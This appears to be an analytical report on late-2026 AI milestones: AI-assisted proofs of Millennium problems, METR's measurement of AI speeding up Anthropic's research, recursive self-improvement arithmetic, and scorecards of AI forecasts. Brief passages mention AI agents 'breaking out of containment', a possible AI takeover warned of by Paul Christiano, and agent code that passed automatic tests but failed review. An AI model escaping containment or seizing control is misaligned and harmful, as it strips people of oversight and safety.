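In general, it limits the error to roughly n^(1/2). Earlier in the autumn, AI had proved a weaker version that limits it to roughly n^(7/8). Nobody had previously proved a limit with a fixed exponent below 1. Aaronson says the weaker version has most of the consequences for number theory.

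In the letter announcing the full proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had found two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem and identified the right setting in which to try them on the real one. He writes that Claude then "began to leave me in awe". To study the primes up to X, it proposed repeating a standard construction, the theta lift, about √X times in a chain. The letter's timeline starts with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends six weeks later.

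Alpöge released Lean code with no conventional paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the statement and the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others ran independent kernel checks, and that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the proof from about 17 million lines to 76,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute is still withholding the million-dollar prize because its rules require mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it.

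Forecasters did not expect the proof so soon. In July, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for the 2040s, and it had since moved up to 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there do not keep their entries up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window. It gave a proof a 0.05% chance and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

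Within the following week, traders raised the market price for someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction.

### How theorists responded

Aaronson revised his forecast the most openly. He recalls that twenty years ago, he and his skeptical colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over the world without warning. They said there would be signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, and then AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium problems. They usually concluded, "*That* will be the time to panic!" In September he wrote that both signs had appeared, and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes while he himself had been wrong. He expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

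One strength of his reasoning is that people who name a test in advance cannot easily explain away the result. He criticises those who respond to each success by announcing a new test. But a test named in advance can still be a bad one, as Hofstadter found with chess.

The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because these systems can do much more than mathematics. OpenAI said the model that disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture earlier in 2026 was a general-purpose reasoning model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Deep Blue, by contrast, was built to play chess and could not write software.

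The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Even if he is right about mathematics, AI may not overtake people in mental work they find easier, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines (Moravec's paradox).

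Fortnow called the Navier–Stokes result "an incredible accomplishment" but still did not expect anyone to solve P versus NP soon. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), he wrote that a proof "will have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work". A reader added that the agents had a promising human strategy to follow for Navier–Stokes, but that there is none for P versus NP. This exchange took place in September, before the new construction for Unique Games and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both results make it riskier to assume that AI needs familiar tools.

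Other mathematicians talked mostly about understanding and credit. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had described the Millennium problems as "lighthouses" that focus research, in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. After the Riemann proof, he said that digesting it would take time and that a human collaborator could help, according to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*. Stuff reports that he has also worried about the indiscriminate use of powerful AI solvers.

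Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled" but considered Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. None of these remarks includes a forecast of human-level AI, so none counts as a revision or a refusal to revise.

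Nobody knows what most mathematicians think. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol began collecting colleagues' views in October (Hagen, 2026, *Informal questionnaire for researchers*), but he says it is not a rigorous survey. One commenter wanted proper statistics because it was unclear what people thought "beyond the few who are vocal".

### From mathematics to general ability

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything testable, including AI research. He also argues that this proof should count for more than earlier ones, because people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch. A skeptic could say of the earlier proofs that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines.

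OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems in September and solved one. If each problem independently had a 10% chance of being unusually easy for AI, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the six was easy, compared with 10% for a particular problem named beforehand. A single success in six attempts would therefore not be very surprising.

Gary Marcus's objection that an expert guided Claude is fair. Choosing the approach may have been the hardest part of the work, and no one can tell from the proof whether Claude would have found it without Alpöge. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence of what Claude can do without guidance, because Anthropic reported no human input to its core. But people chose the problem, and a well-known open problem has a precise statement and a large literature, neither of which most research starts with.

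The other objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, because it covers only what people can test, but AI research is slower to test than a proof and the results are less definite. A researcher whose experiments each last a day could run only three or four in a row in the 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes search took. A program can also measure whether a new training method raises a score, but not whether the score measures the right ability. METR's staff found models weak at that kind of judgement.

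Even in mathematics, AI did worse at work that Lean cannot check. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologised for releasing a paper he described as "AI slop". In physics, no program can check whether a theory is right. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page quantum theory of gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reported two days later that the theory was unverified and that other researchers were disputing it.

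Several future observations would help to decide between the two views.

| Observation | If the methods extend widely | If mathematics is a special case |
|---|---|---|
| Famous theorems proved from the problem statement alone | Become common | Stay rare, because experts still supply the approach |
| AI-written theories in physics or biology | Regularly pass new experiments | Multiply, but few survive testing |
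| Work that needs judgement, such as Epoch AI's research tasks | Reaches the employee standard soon | Keeps failing while mathematics races ahead |
| AI research with the same staff and computing power | Speeds up sharply | Speeds up only where a program can score the result |

Proofs found without guidance would answer Marcus's objection, but they would not show that the methods work on problems whose answers nobody can check quickly. Results on judgement would be more informative, because the two views disagree most about them. By November those results favoured the skeptics, since no model had met Epoch AI's employee standard, though the best average score was rising fast.

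The typical survey respondent expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, so few researchers can claim they always expected it to master mathematics this early. Those who were wrong by almost thirty years about mathematics, the easiest subject to check, should at least be less confident in their dates for other subjects.

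## November 2026: AI speeding up AI research, and forecasts for 2027

Research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99%. Once almost no steps need people, the pace depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

This is the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion, which many researchers now call recursive self-improvement. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026) pointed out that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others use it only when AI needs no human help or when growth becomes faster than exponential. The two researchers preferred to ask how strong the feedback is.

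### How the feedback loop works

Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. If better software lets each chip run twice as many AI researchers, research effort per month doubles. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more effort than the last.

Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The effort needed for each doubling of efficiency then grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the effort available per month grows by a factor of 2. So

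time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Effort needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 19% more | 98 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less | 25 months |

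Progress speeds itself up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Nobody has measured r well. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, so the loop would soon stop producing rapid progress.

Computing power also limits progress, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In a simple economic model, research effort is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing power therefore multiplies effort by only 1.41. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.78 / 1.41 = 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down. It would speed up only if r were above 2. This may be too pessimistic, since better algorithms can reduce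 the computing power that experiments need, and companies keep buying chips.

Steps that only people can do set a minimum time. If every doubling includes two weeks of human decisions, ten doublings take at least 20 weeks, however fast AI does the rest of the work.

The METR researchers also considered data shortages and the possibility that AI might improve at research but little else. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Participants in a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

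### METR's measurement at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside study of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the analysis.

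Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

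The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model's ability can be estimated from whichever tests it has taken. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the second slope by the first.

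METR's main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the interval allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An index of ability has no natural unit, so the way the analyst spaces the tasks determines whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large a gain as a rise from 140 to 150, and different spacings change the shape of the trend.

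The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation weakens the case for acceleration. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025.

A single jump in scores can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose scores normally rise by 14 points a year, and one unusually good model adds seven more. Progress that year is 1.5 times the normal rate, but the next year it returns to 14 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make a single jump less likely,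 because they continued on the steeper line. METR dated each unreleased model by the day Anthropic made it available to most employees.

None of this measures progress on work that is hard to grade, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its tests. Ability can also be uneven. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by an author at Redwood Research, tentatively estimates that by March 2026, public models could complete half of a certain class of easily checked software tasks even when they would take a person between a month and several years. The length at which models succeeded 90% of the time was much shorter. A doubled rate on well-specified tasks is therefore weak evidence about the arrival of AGI, but better evidence about the feedback loop, because so much of AI research is programming.

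### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

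AI was still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

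The missing details are needed to estimate r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot verify this. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are still reasons to give METR's judgement some weight. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it criticised the redactions even though it might lose future access for doing so. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review their work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming its own forecast. But METR depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of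 how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

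Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold is also met if the company expects such progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

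### What twice the progress requires of researchers

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup in progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year and compute 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Doubling the total to 3 would require 2.5 units from algorithms, so they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration comes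 from AI.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making progress two to three times faster requires the square of that increase in labour, or about four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

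The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast requires about 16 times as much labour if labour has a third of the weight, but four times as much if it has two thirds.

Cotra found that her estimate was close to what Anthropic's employees reported. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

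In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. Another Anthropic survey had found that employees thought they were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it.

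### Trials of developer speed

METR has used randomised trials to test how well experienced software developers judge their own speed. The developers list real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one.

The latest trial began in August 2025. Developers from an earlier trial finished about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how AI speeds up developers and the need to measure it better.

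In the earlier trial, which covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. One possible reason for the slowdown is that AI-written code needed a lot of correction. When METR gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025).

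The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees overestimated by the same factor, their figure would fall from 12 to 8, which is still close to Cotra's estimate. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same when the claimed effect is so much larger. The trials also measured speed on single tasks with much weaker models, so they are poor evidence about AI research in late 2026. They do strongly suggest that people can sincerely report that AI sped up their work when it actually slowed them down.

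Researchers can also estimate the speedup from output instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher's effective output had therefore at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's argument, one commenter said they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail, and its volume exaggerates the gain.

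### Choosing which experiments to run

Faster programming helps less if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. An AI that chose better experiments could make more progress with the same computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill, often called research taste, in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in the models' programming skill did not affect the results.

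Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it needed about 43% as much to get equally far. In the square-root model, using experiments 2.3 times as efficiently multiplies research effort by about 1.5 without any new chips.

The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would multiply it by 16. But the trend covers less than a year, and it must eventually reach a limit because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

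These results seem to conflict with METR's and Epoch AI's findings that models show poor judgement in research, but differences between the tasks may explain this. A model that is good at finding the next experiment for a given problem may not be good at deciding which problem is worth the effort, or at noticing that a score measures the wrong thing. TasteVal therefore removes one reason to expect a bottleneck, but people may still have to choose the goals.

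### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecast five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much faster progress was because of AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, the part due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

They estimated that this put real events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In April they had thought events were moving more slowly than in the story.

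It was also far outside their expectations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because it assumed a smaller early speed-up. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

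They then used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | What it does | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
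| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that better software alone can keep speeding up progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Some methods give two dates because they depend on a further assumption. The date from research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The date from uplift per index point is December if employees' reports are accurate, and July if AI was providing no meaningful help a year ago.

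The research taste and automation methods leave out any further acceleration, so their dates are too late if the feedback loop grows stronger. The filtered model includes that acceleration. To produce it, the forecasters ran their existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In most of those runs, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, which helps explain the very early date. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

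The forecasters said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, an AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The six methods' similar dates are weaker support than six independent forecasts would be, because the methods share most of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's internal data or employees' reports, and the filtered model depends on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

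The filter also treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the old model was right to give a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and that METR would report one in 60% of the cases where it was real and in 10% of the others. Out of 100 possible futures, METR would report the speed-up correctly in 2.4 and wrongly in 9.6, so a reported speed-up would have only a 20% chance of being real. Someone who fully trusted the old model should have concluded that METR had probably overestimated. The forecasters instead concluded that their model was wrong, which is reasonable after such a large surprise. But if the model was wrong, its surviving runs are also a less reliable guide to what happens next.

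### Other forecasters

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She estimated that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is not her median forecast, and it requires feedback strong enough to overcome the limits on ideas and computing power.

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is far above that, but the bottom of its range falls within Greenblatt's. If progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speedup due to AI is a factor of 1.24. The case for revising his forecast therefore depends on METR's measurement, which METR admits could be off by a wide margin.

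In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would delay its effects, and he gave even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Superintelligence is a harder milestone, so his forecast moved by more than two years. Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, but he is warning about a risk, not predicting when AI will surpass people at everything.

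Others had shortened their forecasts before METR's report. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He relied on public information and said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly. In the spring, Todd had considered AI companies' revenue as possible evidence of an acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had long been growing faster than OpenAI, so total growth would rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company sped up. In November, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close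 to fully automating it by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues used the same data, so Todd's forecast does not independently confirm theirs.

These milestones are easy to confuse. A superhuman AI researcher has to do better than the best people working without AI. Cotra used a stricter test in her January predictions: the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. An AI could pass the first test and fail the second if people and AI working together were still much faster than AI alone. Clark's milestone, an AI building its successor, may be easier than either, because the AI could do it slowly and badly. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), she warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

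News reports tend to give only the earliest date. For example, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, says that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, but gives no probability.

Mowshowitz was less surprised than most. He thought that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic described how fast they were moving, and that some were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

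## How forecasts made since 2021 have scored

Dated forecasts made since 2021 have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI can do, though not its effect on jobs. The AI pioneers of the 1960s, by contrast, expected too much too soon. Among recent forecasters, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI specialists did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies often predicted advances too early.

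### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. They could change their answers until the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament in 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

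| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single event given a 2.3% chance could happen by luck, but superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. This would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but all of them came from the same improvement in language models.

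The experts may simply have been optimistic about their own fields, rather than better at understanding AI. In green technology, the domain experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

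Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Caution works well on such questions, which may be why people with excellent records in geopolitics did badly on AI.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. Keeping the same people makes it easier to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who was surveyed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

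The experts who replied differed somewhat from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Correcting for these differences barely changed the results.

The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check, to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The score reached 94% in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which is only about 4% a year if spread evenly. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. AI solved one of the problems, or substantially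 helped to solve it, in September 2026.

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

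For the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, which is METR's original trend since 2019. At the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.5 hours. All three groups therefore gave forecasts close to the old trend, although METR had published evidence of a faster one in January.

AI models may soon compete with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a test that compares the two. But general forecasting skill does not guarantee good forecasts of AI, as Claude's poor forecast of the Riemann proof suggests.

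### Benjamin Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He included his own forecasts, most of them for the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

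| Question | His forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 | 7% chance | Solved in September |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Open, on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, 2027 | 12% | Open, 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
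| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open, possibly too high |

His FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, yet AI passed it within months. Most people did not forecast AI's progress in mathematics well, including the surveyed AI researchers, whose median date for such a result was 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted this progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

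Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, written as an unusually fast scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year. These errors matter because a developer cannot raise revenue just by training on test questions. Customers have to find the product worth paying for.

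Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now. He too had written that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

Todd chose the questions, so the comparison is not a neutral sample. He also had a view to defend, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But his account of his own errors makes the scoring more credible.

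Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes them look too slow. A forecast is clearly too slow once AI reaches the predicted score ahead of time, but nobody can be sure it was too fast until the deadline passes. In the table, all three settled forecasts were too slow, and the one most likely to be too fast was still open.

### A survey with one deadline

An earlier survey by AI Digest avoids early scoring because every question had the same deadline, the end of 2025. The 421 respondents expected fast progress, with half predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts and the results.

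| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

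They were right about mathematics, too optimistic about repairing software, and too pessimistic about security and computer use, a much more mixed record than Todd describes. A smaller group was too optimistic about FrontierMath. In *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on the prediction site Metaculus, fifteen forecasters had a median of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

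The survey caused part of the revenue error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the true figure, to $19.2 billion, would have given too low a forecast.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for the first three years.

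| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Nineteen predictions were correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for predictions further into the future.

These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland. Some predictions are also hard to grade. One was that in 2024 companies would spend their money adapting existing models "rather than training new or bigger ones". Companies did both that year, so two careful graders could easily disagree.

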